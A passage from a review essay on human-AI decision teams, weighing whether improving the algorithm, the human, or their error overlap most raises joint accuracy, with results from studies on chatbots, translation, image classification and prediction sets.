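The gain from having an AI was 8.1 points larger with GPT-4o than with Llama. Kong and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the worker's first answer was right and whether the AI's was, then calculated how much the two groups would have gained if workers in both had behaved identically within each category. This reproduced about 93% of the difference (95% confidence interval 68% to 148%). Workers apparently responded to wrong answers from GPT-4o and Llama in much the same way, but GPT-4o gave fewer of them. The paper's counts imply that workers ended up right about 92% of the time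 when the AI was right and 35% of the time when it was wrong.

This is good evidence that a better algorithm improves joint decisions, but it doesn't show that a better algorithm helps more than a better human would, because nobody varied the workers' accuracy. The 93% also depends partly on the workers, since the categories take into account whether the worker was right. The Llama group happened to start about 2.5 points more accurate, which left it less to gain and accounts for part of the 8.1 points.

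The estimate of β = 0.285 comes from comparing the weights that workers seemed to put on each side's evidence with the ideal weights. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got a question right in up to 50 attempts. In about 62% of cases, the AI was right every time or wrong every time, which counts as extremely strong evidence. The workers saw only one conversation, not the 50 attempts, so some of their apparent undertrust may come from missing information.

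A simulation gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy would improve if workers made better use of the same advice. Whenever a worker and the AI disagreed, a statistical rule picked the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, probably because they could read the AI's reasoning and judge whether it made sense. Replacing Llama with GPT-4o improved final accuracy by 5.6 points, about twice the 2.6 points that the rule would have added with GPT-4o.

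Double-counting seems not to have mattered much here. Kong and colleagues' preferred method puts the overlap at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Another method gives 48% and 37%, making GPT-4o's overlap the larger one, so neither pair of figures is very reliable. But all four are far below 86%, the overlap at which an AI could start to make workers with this level of trust less accurate.

### Counting every question

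Excluding conversations without a definite answer makes the weaker model look more accurate than it is. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analyse the ChatBench data without excluding them and use each model's accuracy when it answered alone. GPT-4o was right 71% of the time and Llama 39%, compared with 55.5% for people alone. With a person in the conversation, the 32-point gap between the models shrank to about six points.

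Each point of AI accuracy therefore adds about 0.2 points of joint accuracy, compared with nearly 0.6 in Kong and colleagues' narrower sample. The difference matters to anyone choosing software because benchmark scores normally include every question. Chang and colleagues likewise found that the accuracy of an AI working alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it.

Riedl and Weidmann also estimate that one person's advantage over another in solo ability, measured in log-odds, is only 46% as large when each works with an AI. At a joint accuracy of about 75%, roughly the average in these data, each extra percentage point of solo accuracy goes with about a third of a point of joint accuracy. The comparison with the algorithm is rough, since it uses existing differences between people rather than the effects of training, but by this measure a point of human accuracy improves joint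 decisions more than a point of algorithm accuracy.

The most persuasive argument for the algorithm is that it is easier to improve, so improving it can be the better choice even if a point of its accuracy is worth less than a point of human accuracy. To match the six-point gain from switching models, people would have to improve their accuracy by more than 15 points. Switching models takes a moment, and few employers could raise their average worker's knowledge by that much.

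Knowing the subject and working well with an AI were also fairly separate abilities, correlated at 0.34. People who were good at working with an AI had a larger advantage on questions the AI tended to get right, but people who were good at answering alone did not. When people using GPT-4o changed a right answer to a wrong one, the AI's advice had usually been correct, so a more accurate model can't do much to prevent that kind of error.

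### Thirteen models, from weak to strong

Two models are too few to show how joint performance changes as an algorithm improves. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. Better models improved both the speed and the quality of their work. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, the translators finished 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale.

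Translators who had been slower on a test without AI gained the most. Their time per task fell by 21.1% for each tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for faster translators. If speed is a fair measure of expertise in translation, this agrees with Amin and colleagues' result that experts gain less from the same AI.

The 2025 study used the same design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. On analytical and writing tasks, people with any AI produced better work than people without one, but how good the AI was made no measurable difference to quality. Grades for people with AI stayed near 4.35 whether they had an early model or one of the best.

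People improved the work of weak models, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 on their own, but worsened the work of the strongest, which scored between 5 and 6. Better algorithms therefore added almost nothing to the quality of the joint work, even though the algorithms themselves were improving fast.

Merali concludes that people pull a strong model's work back towards their own level. They may also have used the better models to save time instead of raising quality, since finishing sooner meant earning more per minute. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the quickest option was to hand in a strong model's answer unchanged, and this would usually also have earned the bonus for a grade of 5 or more. Either people didn't recognise how good the answers were, or they didn't get such good answers from the chatbot. Translators may have found it easier to see when a draft needed no changes.

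Evidence from other tasks is similarly mixed. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis, found that AI improved people's performance by a wide margin when the AI alone was stronger than the human, but not when the human was stronger. That supports investing in the algorithm if the goal is to do better than people working alone, but it doesn't show that those teams did better than the AI. In radiology, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions didn't improve average performance because radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. These trained specialists made both of the errors in Kong and colleagues' model.

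Most of the models in these experiments are now old. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B, on tasks where the model had to decide whether to act itself or involve a human. Both always acted themselves when their own route to the solution was at least as short as the human's. When the human's route was shorter, they involved the human in 82.5% of their opening decisions. If that ability carries over to other work, a better algorithm could improve joint decisions by choosing when to ask for help, a benefit that Kong and colleagues' model leaves out. But the study compared only four models and varied the task instead of giving similar workers stronger and weaker AIs, so it can't show how much a newer model's accuracy improves the final decision.

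## The view that overlapping errors matter more than either accuracy

If a doctor and an algorithm always make the same mistakes, neither can correct the other, however accurate both are. The third view therefore holds that the overlap between their errors matters more than the accuracy of either. To benefit from making different mistakes, the pair also needs a way to tell who is right when they disagree.

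### Why two votes are no better than one

Suppose a human and an algorithm each answer a yes/no question without indicating how confident they are. Yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and the pattern of errors is the same whichever is correct. Both partners are right in a share b of cases, only the human is right in a share h, and only the algorithm is right in a share m.

The human's accuracy is b + h and the algorithm's is b + m, so their accuracies differ by h − m. If the human is more accurate, h is larger than m, and the human is right in most disagreements. Nothing distinguishes one disagreement from another, so the best rule is to side with the human in all of them. Joint accuracy is then b + h, the same as the human's alone. Overruling the pair when they agree would lower joint accuracy, because two partners who both beat guessing are right together more often than they are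 wrong together.

Suppose the human is right 80% of the time, the algorithm is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. At least one of them is then right in 94% of cases, but a rule that sees only their answers can't be right in more than 80%. Such a rule can't distinguish the 14% of cases in which only the algorithm is right from the 24% in which only the human is, so it does best by following the human. This limit doesn't depend on how correlated their errors are.

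To do better than its more accurate partner alone, the pair has to find disagreements in which the less accurate partner is probably right. When the algorithm is more accurate, this amounts to *human correction*, which means that the human must be right more often than wrong when the joint decision sides with the human against the algorithm. Confidence can help to find these cases, and so can a third opinion, such as the second human's in the hybrid confirmation tree.

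Knowing how each partner tends to err can also help. Suppose half of all patients are ill, and a doctor correctly diagnoses 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy. A program never raises a false alarm but misses 40% of the ill, so it is also right 80% of the time. The clinic treats everyone the program flags and otherwise follows the doctor. If the doctor catches 80% of the ill patients the program misses, the clinic correctly diagnoses 92% of the ill and 80% of the healthy, or 86% of all patients.

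### How correlation and the accuracy gap combine

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied pairs whose confidence was known. They distorted each of 1,200 photographs to four different degrees, producing 4,800 images. 145 people sorted these into 16 categories, such as bear, truck and oven, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same images. A statistical model used images with known answers to learn how the confidence of each classifier, human or network, related to the correct answer. It then combined the answers of pairs of classifiers on new images.

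Much of the benefit came from information beyond the answers themselves, as expected from the two-vote argument. On the most distorted images, human-machine pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only their answers. Adding the human's confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the machine's instead raised it to 70.7%. Using both and correcting for each partner's habitual errors in particular categories raised it to 74.8%.

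The model also estimated the correlation between two classifiers' underlying scores for the same image. It was about 0.4 between a human and a machine, 0.7 between two humans, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines.

In the theory behind the model, a partner's skill, r, is the distance between its average score for the correct label and for the others, measured in units of noise. For a question with two answers, solo accuracy is Φ(r/√2), so r² is the same quantity as Kong and colleagues' capability τ. If ρ is the correlation, r_s the stronger partner's skill and r_w the weaker partner's, the formula that Steyvers and colleagues give for the pair's skill can be rearranged as

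r_pair² = r_s² + (r_w − ρr_s)² / (1 − ρ²).

The second term is the pair's gain over its stronger member. It depends on both the correlation and the accuracy gap, and it is zero when ρ equals r_w/r_s. The table gives joint accuracy on two-answer questions for an evenly matched pair and an uneven one.

| Correlation | Both right 76.0% alone | One right 92.1%, the other 76.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 94.3% |
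| 0.4 | 80.1% | 92.3% |
| 0.5 | 79.3% | 92.1% |
| 0.7 | 77.8% | 92.9% |

The evenly matched pair gains at every correlation below 1. The uneven pair gains almost nothing at 0.4 and nothing at 0.5. It gains again at 0.7, but only because the ideal rule treats the weaker partner's score as evidence against the answer it supports. At that correlation, the weaker partner's score mostly reflects noise that both partners share, so subtracting it from the stronger partner's score leaves a cleaner signal. Few people would use a colleague's advice this way, so in practice r_w/r_s is closer to an upper limit on useful correlation.

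For the evenly matched pair, lowering the error correlation from 0.4 to zero adds 4.0 points to joint accuracy. Raising both partners' accuracy from 76.0% to 79.9%, or just one partner's to 82.4%, would add roughly as much if the correlation stayed at 0.4.

Overlap also affects which partner to improve. The uneven pair has the same accuracies as the doctor and algorithm in the earlier example, where a one-point gain by the stronger partner raised joint accuracy about four times as much as the same gain by the weaker one. At a correlation of 0.4, a one-point gain raises joint accuracy by 0.94 points if the stronger partner makes it and by 0.06 if the weaker one does. The weaker partner contributes so little new information that improving it does little for joint accuracy, unless the improvement also makes its errors more independent.

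Steyvers and colleagues test whether a human and a machine together do better than two humans and better than two machines, which is a stricter test of complementarity than beating each partner alone. This is the relevant comparison for someone deciding which partner to add. Under the two-answer formula, with correlations close to their estimates, a machine that is right 92.1% of the time gains more from a human than from an equally accurate second machine if the human is right at least 84.5% of the time. If the human's scores were uncorrelated with the machine's, 72.0% would be enough. In the experiment, pairing a human with AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, did not always beat pairing two humans.

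### Knowing when the algorithm is right

*Confidence sensitivity* measures how well a partner's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* expresses it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence is uninformative, and 1 means it separates right from wrong perfectly.

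The paper works out how well an ideal user would do with a given AI. The user accepts the AI's answer when its confidence implies a better chance of being right than the user's own, and otherwise keeps their own answer. Consider a user who is right 55% of the time, and two AIs:

| | Accurate AI | Sensitive AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's solo accuracy | 66% | 55% |
| Confidence sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.99 |
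| Correct AI answers the user accepts, per 100 cases | 54.9 | 52.3 |
| Wrong AI answers the user accepts | 16.5 | 2.3 |
| Cases the user decides alone | 28.6 | 45.5 |
| Of these, cases the user gets right | 15.7 | 25.0 |
| Joint accuracy | 70.6% | 77.3% |

The team with the less accurate AI scores almost seven points higher. The user can identify nearly all of that AI's mistakes from its confidence, and then gets more than half of those cases right.

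An experiment with 110 people supported this. They watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and judged which of four colours was the most common, then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could revise their own. People given the 66% accurate AI from the table reached a final accuracy of 69%, while those given the 55% accurate AI reached 78%. With the AI's accuracy held at 66%, raising its sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.99 increased people's final accuracy from 67% to 78%.

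A more accurate AI could still have helped. With sensitivity at 0.99, the formula predicts 82.4% for an AI that is right 66% of the time, five points more than for the 55% AI. In the experiment, both groups finished at 78%, perhaps partly because the group with the more accurate AI started at 53% and the other at 57%.

These results show that accuracy isn't all that matters, but they are weak evidence about overlapping errors, because the formula assumes that the user is as accurate when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If the cases that confuse the AI are also hard for people, the user will do worse on the cases the AI passes to them. With the sensitive AI, a user who got 45% of those cases right would lower joint accuracy to 72.7%. Sensitivity and accuracy also tend to go together. Across 102 versions of open language models on one reading test, their correlation was 0.84, so a buyer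 will rarely have to give up one to get the other.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* In their model, the human either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone, so the AI's accuracy matters only in cases where the human would accept its answer.

For example, suppose a human is right 80% of the time on every kind of case and accepts the AI's answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. An AI that is 78% sure of every answer, and right 78% of the time, never changes a decision, so joint accuracy stays at 80%. Another AI is right 95% of the time on half the cases and 55% on the rest, and its confidence shows which half a case belongs to. Its overall accuracy is only 75%, but joint accuracy rises to 87.5%. Improving this AI from 55% to 75% on the harder half would raise its overall accuracy by ten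 points but leave joint accuracy unchanged.

Bansal and colleagues tried to build such AIs by training them for the team's payoff, which rises with correct decisions and falls with mistakes and human effort. On artificial data designed to illustrate the point, this lowered a simple classifier's accuracy from 85.8% to 69.3% but raised the team's average payoff from 0.593 to 0.654. On four real datasets, covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the payoff calculated from the AI's own probabilities usually rose, but the payoff from actual decisions fell every time. The users were simulated and perfectly rational. The argument that the most accurate AI need not be the best teammate is sound, but these experiments don't show that training for teamwork produces a better teammate.

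### Why confidence guarantees nothing by itself

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a pair that settles disagreements by following the more confident member can be less accurate than either member alone, even when both are *calibrated*. If a calibrated partner gives many patients a 60% chance of illness, 60% of them are ill.

In a case produced by the construction in their proof, three of twelve patients are ill. The doctor can't tell these three from two of the healthy patients, so she gives all five a 60% chance of illness, and she is certain that the other seven are healthy. The software doesn't distinguish the ill patients from those seven, so it gives all ten a 30% chance, and it correctly rules out illness in the remaining two. Both are calibrated. The software is more confident about the three ill patients, because 30%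 is further from 50% than 60% is, and following it means missing all three.

If we add twelve more patients for whom the doctor and the software swap roles, each alone judges 19 of the 24 patients correctly, or 79.2%. Following whichever is more confident gives the right answer for 18, or 75%. Yet a rule fitted to the pair's past record could get all 24 right, because a patient is ill exactly when neither the doctor nor the software is certain.

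By the theorem, nearly every rule has this problem. If a fixed, non-random rule turns two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes/no answer and is never less accurate than the *worst* partner in any situation, it must essentially always follow the same partner. The only real exception is that the rule can safely switch to a partner who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because a calibrated partner who is certain is never wrong.

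The theorem is about guarantees, so it allows any relationship between the partners' predictions, including ones that may be rare in practice. It covers only the accuracy of yes/no decisions. Peng and colleagues point out that averaging the probabilities does carry a guarantee when performance is measured by squared error, and that the theorem doesn't obviously extend to questions with more than two answers. They say partners can do better if their predictions are independent, or if data is used to learn how the predictions relate to each other and to the truth. Steyvers and colleagues did the latter by fitting their model to images with known answers.

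### How much overlap a pair can afford

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* goes further and proposes a threshold of error correlation above which no rule based on answers and confidence can produce complementarity. For two partners with the same accuracy a, the threshold is approximately a. A footnote limits the underlying formula to partners close to chance. For equal partners, the formula becomes a²/(1 − a), which exceeds 1 once accuracy passes about 62%. No correlation can be higher than 1, so above that accuracy the threshold can't rule out complementarity.

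The paper also says that near-perfect partners need near-zero correlation, but both versions of its threshold rise with accuracy, which implies that more accurate partners can tolerate more correlation. Its formula for joint accuracy is also a problem, because it gives 97.7% for two independent partners who are each right 80% of the time, although at least one of them is right in only 96% of cases. In Steyvers and colleagues' model, there is no such threshold for equally accurate partners, because they gain at every correlation below 1. The paper's data do support a looser claim. Among 4,000 human-AI pairs from the image experiment, those below the estimated threshold gained 4.2 points on average, and those above it gained 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero.

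*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* derives a more reliable limit for a forecaster who knows only that an AI is at least somewhat informative. The forecaster can be sure of benefiting from the AI only if

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the human's forecasts that is noise),

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two partners' errors and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. So the overlap that a pair can afford depends on accuracy. It is larger when the AI is more informative and smaller when the human is more precise. If the forecaster knows the AI's track record, the limit disappears, and any information the human lacks is useful. In the advice model, the duplicated share of evidence, λ, has a similar role for people who neglect it.

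The same paper gives a small real example of a less accurate AI that improves joint predictions more. A language model predicted the results of 43 social science experiments that people had also predicted. With an ordinary prompt, its mean squared error was 0.0285 and its errors had a correlation of 0.22 with the humans'. Combining the two lowered the humans' error, after recalibration, from 0.00524 to 0.00510. A prompt that asked for contrarian reasoning raised the model's error to 0.0351 but changed the correlation to −0.34, and the combined error fell to 0.00490. The improvements are tiny, and this was the only prompt tested that turned a positive correlation negative. On a set of general forecasting questions, where the correlation was initially 0.96, the same prompt made the model much more accurate but reduced the combined error only from 0.154 to 0.153.

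### Accuracy still limits the gain

The best reply to this view is that, for a fixed overlap, accuracy determines how much there is to gain. Shi and colleagues show that a perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever the human or the AI has it, beats the more accurate partner by the share of cases in which only the less accurate partner is right. If both partners have accuracy a and their errors have correlation ρ, this gain is a(1 − a)(1 − ρ).

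| Accuracy of each partner | Largest possible gain, ρ = 0 | Largest possible gain, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24.0 points | 14.4 points |
| 80% | 16.0 points | 9.6 points |
| 90% | 9.0 points | 5.4 points |
| 99% | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |

Less accurate partners have more to gain from each other, but they don't end up more accurate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, two partners at 80% accuracy could reach at most 89.6% together. Removing the correlation would raise that maximum to 96.0%, and improving both partners to 90% would raise it to 95.4%. Neither change is clearly more important, so the choice between them depends on which is easier to make.

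Shi and colleagues' data show how much low error overlap can help when accuracy is similar. On their AI safety questions, the human committees were about as accurate as Gemini, one of the two AI models tested. A perfect selector choosing between a model's answer and the humans' answer would have reached 78.1% to 79.1% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when choosing between Gemini and the other model, Sonnet. Errors had a correlation of 0.41 in the human-model pairs and 0.60 between the two models.

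Almost none of this potential turned into better decisions. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, partners and confidence measures, and even the best selection rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better partner alone. The models' stated confidence had a sensitivity of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, far below the 0.99 that worked well in the dot experiment. These pairs would gain more from a better way of telling which partner is right than from a further reduction in overlapping errors.

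When the algorithm is very accurate, the pair gains little even if they always choose the right answer when either has it. The human can help only where the algorithm is wrong, so an algorithm that is right 95% of the time leaves at most five percentage points to gain, however much their errors overlap. If the human is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the most they can gain is 3.5 points, and to come close to that they would have to recognise nearly every case where the human is right and the algorithm is wrong.

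## Does the result depend on who chooses last and how many options are shown?

In the shortlist model that favours the human, the algorithm always removes options and the human picks from the rest, but the mathematics doesn't require these roles. Donahue and colleagues point out that the two could instead be a pair of recommendation algorithms or two levels of a human committee. A designer could also change the length of the list or drop one partner.

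### Swapping the roles

In that model, improving the human helps more only because the human chooses last. If the doctor instead narrows three diagnoses to two and the program picks between them, improving the program helps more. When both start at φ = 1, increasing the program's φ to 1.3 raises joint accuracy to 74.3%, while the same increase for the doctor raises it only to 71.4%.

The advantage also shrinks if the designer can drop a partner. The table shows the best accuracy the designer can achieve after one partner improves from φ = 1 to 1.3 and the other stays at 1.

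| What the designer can choose | Human improved | Algorithm improved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the algorithm shortlists and the human picks | 74.34% | 71.36% |
| That arrangement, or either partner alone | 74.34% | 74.25% |
| Either order, or either partner alone | 74.34% | 74.34% |

In the second row, the improved algorithm does better by deciding alone than by giving two options to a human who errs more often. This cuts the human's advantage from 3 percentage points to less than a tenth of a point, and letting the algorithm choose last removes the rest.

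With all these arrangements available, the best achievable accuracy depends on how accurate the two partners are and not on which of them is human. If one partner has φ = 1.3 and the other φ = 1, the stronger one should choose last. One more percentage point of solo accuracy then adds about 0.65 points to joint accuracy if the stronger partner gains it, and 0.34 if the weaker one does. If the stronger partner's lead over one with φ = 1 is more than about 8 points, it should work alone, and small improvements to the weaker partner add nothing to joint accuracy. So a designer who can choose any of these arrangements should usually improve whichever partner is already better, unless the weaker one is much cheaper to improve.

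Most designers can't freely decide whether the human or the algorithm chooses last. A hiring manager can't read 500 applications to draw up a shortlist for a program, and a hospital may not let software make the final diagnosis. In those settings the human has to choose last, and the human's accuracy may well matter more than the algorithm's. But that is because of limits on who can do which job, and it could change if those limits did.

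### How the length of the list shifts the balance

The chance that the best option makes the list has a simple formula in the Mallows model. Take the other n − 1 options in any order and insert the best one. Putting it first adds no inversions. Putting it second adds one, because one worse option now stands above it, and putting it in place j adds j − 1. Each inversion multiplies the probability by q = exp(−φ), so the probabilities of first, second and third place are in the proportions 1 : q : q², and so on down the ranking. The best option makes the list if it lands in one of the first k places, which has probability

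(1 + q + … + q^(k−1)) / (1 + q + … + q^(n−1)) = (1 − q^k) / (1 − q^n).

The next table applies this to ten options, with both partners at φ = 1. Applying the same insertion argument to both rankings gives the human's chance of picking the best option from the list. The last two columns show the change in joint accuracy, in percentage points, when one partner improves to φ = 1.3.

| Options on the list | Best option is on it | Human picks it if it is there | Joint accuracy | Algorithm improves | Human improves |
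|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (algorithm decides) | 63.2% | 100% | 63.2% | +9.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 86.5% | 78.5% | 67.9% | +3.2 | +4.6 |
| 3 | 95.0% | 70.1% | 66.6% | +0.7 | +6.9 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 64.6% | 64.2% | −0.2 | +8.9 |
| 10 (human decides) | 100% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 0 | +9.5 |

In the table, each extra place on the list makes the algorithm's job easier and the human's harder. The algorithm fails only if it leaves the best option off the list, and each extra place cuts the chance of that by nearly two-thirds. With five places it fails in 0.7% of cases, so a better algorithm has almost no failures left to prevent. The small loss from a better algorithm is the effect described earlier, in which it fills the list with stronger rivals. With five places the human has to reject four rivals, rather than the one on a list of two, and does hardly better than with no list.

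The same shift happens in the Plackett–Luce example with nine equally tempting wrong answers. Improving the algorithm helps more when the list has two options, but improving the human helps more when it has three. Adding the third option raises joint accuracy from 85.0% to 87.4%. Raising the human's solo accuracy from 66.7% to 75% then lifts joint accuracy to 90.4%, while the same improvement in the algorithm lifts it to 88.9%. The length of the list can therefore determine which partner's accuracy matters more in shortlisting.

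*Designing Agentic AI Workflow Portfolios under Imperfect Selection and Compute Cost* (2026) shows that under Plackett–Luce choice, the chance of picking a right option depends only on the share of right options on the list. It is therefore harder to pick a right answer when one option in ten is right than when one in two is, but five in ten is as easy as one in two. Lengthening a list of diagnoses makes the choice harder because only one of them is right, while lengthening a list of draft emails may not, if a good share of the extra drafts are also acceptable.

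A long list doesn't help much if the algorithm's search is weak. When there are many options, the chance that a list of k places includes the best one is very nearly 1 − exp(−φk), so an algorithm with a tenth of the φ needs ten times as many places for the same chance. Including the best option 95% of the time takes three places at φ = 1 and thirty at φ = 0.1.

The manager with 500 applications has time for only ten interviews. If the program's φ is 0.1, the best applicant gets an interview 63% of the time, and even a manager with perfect judgment can't do better than that. Interview training can't raise this limit, but doubling the program's φ raises it to 86%. Even with a φ of 0.1, the program puts the best of the 500 applicants in its top thirty 95% of the time, so it is not obviously a bad program. The algorithm becomes the bottleneck again whenever its search is weak enough that, to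 reliably include the best option, it would have to pass on many more options than the human has time to look at.

### Lists that differ from the chooser's own ranking

So far, both partners have made random errors around the same correct ranking. Song and colleagues let the algorithm aim at a different ranking from the human's and asked which differences help. In their proof, they swap two options at a time in the algorithm's ranking. If only the best option has any value, swapping two of the others always helps when it moves down the one the human tends to rank higher, because the best option then appears more often beside an option the human can reject. Moving the best option down always hurts. Repeating the helpful swaps leads to the ideal ranking described earlier, with the best option first and the others in reverse order. The worst ranking has the others in their correct order and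 the best option last.

The advice changes if the second-best option is also worth having. With three options, a human with φ = 1 picks the best one more often when the alternative is the worst (84.4%) than when it is the second-best (73.1%), but a wrong pick then yields the worst option. If the worst option is worth nothing, pairing it with the best is better only when the second-best is worth less than about 42% of the best. That may hold for diagnoses, where a near miss can be useless, but it probably doesn't for job applicants. Song and colleagues' more general conditions are consistent with this. Disagreement tends to help when one option is far more valuable than those the algorithm reorders and the human is reasonably accurate. It tends to hurt when the human is very noisy or the reordered options are nearly as good as the best.

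Shahkar and colleagues apply the idea to two partners who are both mistaken. Suppose one partner's most likely ranking puts option 2 above the best option, and the other's puts option 3 above it. With three options and φ = 1, each partner alone finds the best option only 24.5% of the time. When one shortlists two options and the other picks, they find it 51.1% of the time, because the first usually removes the option that would have misled the second. Two copies of the same partner would still find it only 24.5% of the time. Swapping the roles makes no difference here because the two mistakes are symmetric.

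The order matters again when the first partner's most likely ranking is correct but the second's puts option 2 above the best option. The pair is right 35.8% of the time if the mistaken partner chooses last and 56.2% of the time if the mistaken partner draws up the list. Both are worse than the 66.5% the first partner achieves alone. Shahkar and colleagues prove that partners with different mistakes gain from each other when each ranks the same number of wrong options above the right one and no wrong option is above it in both rankings, though the Mallows version of the proof needs some mild extra assumptions. When one partner makes more mistakes than the other, a gain isn't guaranteed even if their mistakes are different.

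Shahkar and colleagues partially tested this with six language models, although removing one of four answer options left little room for improvement. When the same model played both roles, its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every subject.

For pairs of different models, the researchers looked separately at questions on which the two were about equally likely to be right. Pairs tended to gain when both models ranked the right answer first or when they ranked different wrong answers first, and to lose when both ranked the same wrong answer first. This fits the theory and the earlier results on error overlap.

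The earlier finding that the stronger model tended to choose last in successful pairs fits the role-swapping argument. But Shahkar and colleagues don't report how much each pair's accuracy changed when its two models swapped roles, so the size of the effect is unclear. A direct comparison would be easy to run and would test the argument much better.

*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) also provides evidence that differences help, but it combined the answers of teams chosen from 11 open-weight models instead of using shortlists. Picking members that failed on different questions, or that spread their probability differently over the possible answers, gave consistent gains across 13 multiple-choice benchmarks.

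### Lists that change length from case to case

A fixed-length list has as many options for an easy case as for a hard one. A *prediction set* is a shortlist whose length varies, built to contain the right answer with a chosen probability. Designers usually build one by conformal prediction. They take cases with known answers and record how much probability a classifier gave the right answer in each. They then set a cut-off that, say, 95% of those probabilities meet. For a new case, the list contains every answer whose probability meets the cut-off, so it includes the right one about 95% of the time. The list is longer when the classifier is less confident.

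In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022), Straitouri and three colleagues simulated experts who had to choose from such lists. There were ten possible answers, and the researchers tuned the cut-off for each combination of expert and classifier. The table gives the resulting joint accuracy.

| Expert's solo accuracy | Classifier 30% | Classifier 50% | Classifier 70% | Classifier 90% |
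|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 58% | 75% | 91% |
| 50% | 55% | 68% | 80% | 93% |
| 70% | 72% | 79% | 87% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

The human expert always chooses last here, but raising the expert's accuracy doesn't help more than raising the classifier's. When each is 50% accurate, their joint accuracy is 68%. Raising the expert's accuracy to 70% increases joint accuracy to 79%, and raising the classifier's to 70% instead increases it to 80%. Swapping the two accuracies never changes joint accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, and any difference favours having the more accurate classifier.

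The likely reason is that the cut-off lets the classifier narrow the expert's choice more in some cases than in others. When the classifier is confident, the list may contain a single answer, which leaves the expert nothing to choose. With a poor classifier, the best cut-off keeps nearly every answer on the list, so the expert decides. A poor classifier therefore does little harm to a good expert's decisions, as the bottom row shows. The test conditions were easy, though, because the simulated experts followed the Plackett–Luce rule that the researchers used to tune the cut-off, and all the wrong answers were about equally tempting.

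*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what type of thing a name in a sentence refers to. Some people had no help, some saw the classifier's top three answers, and some saw a prediction set, which is a list of answers that varies in length. The two kinds of list were about equally likely to contain the right answer, and people could also give answers that weren't listed. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with prediction sets than with the top three answers.

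Cresswell and colleagues then repeated the object task with a weaker classifier, which was right 61.1% of the time instead of 83.3%. The stronger classifier helped people much more when the lists varied in length than when they always had three options. It made both kinds of list more likely to contain the right answer, by similar amounts, but many more of the variable lists now contained only one option, while people with fixed lists still had to choose among three. This is the best experimental support for the idea that the length of the list determines how much a better algorithm helps. However, it was an unplanned follow-up with 50 people in each group, and it didn't vary human accuracy.

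A second follow-up varied the length of the lists. In the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with lists averaging 2.49 options, and 56.9% with lists averaging 2.77 from the same classifier. The difference could be due to chance, but most of it seems to come from fewer single-answer lists. The classifier alone did better than both groups, at 67.2%, and it also beat people with lists in the name task. People with lists beat both the classifier and unaided people only in the object task, where unaided people were already better than the classifier.

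A classifier produces longer lists for harder cases, so in ordinary use the effect of a list's length is hard to separate from the effect of difficulty. Cresswell and colleagues found that people without any help also did worse on the cases with long lists. To separate the two effects, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, showed each photograph with every list that the method could produce for it. Their 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers about distorted photographs from the study by Steyvers and colleagues. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. When the list contained the right answer, people did better with shorter lists among photographs of similar difficulty, except on easy photographs, which nearly everyone got right whatever the length.

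Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also tested whether people should be free to choose an answer outside the list. One group had to choose from the list, while another could select "Other" and give any answer. The group restricted to the list was more accurate at every sensible cut-off. People in the other group could supply a right answer that the list had left out, but they did this less often than they got a case wrong when the list included the right answer. So the person who makes the final choice doesn't necessarily need every option, at least for ordinary people looking at pictures. A specialist with information that the classifier lacks might make better use of the freedom.

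According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), the best way to use a prediction set is not fully defined. A 95% guarantee holds on average over many cases, and a doctor can't tell from it how likely each answer on a particular patient's list is.

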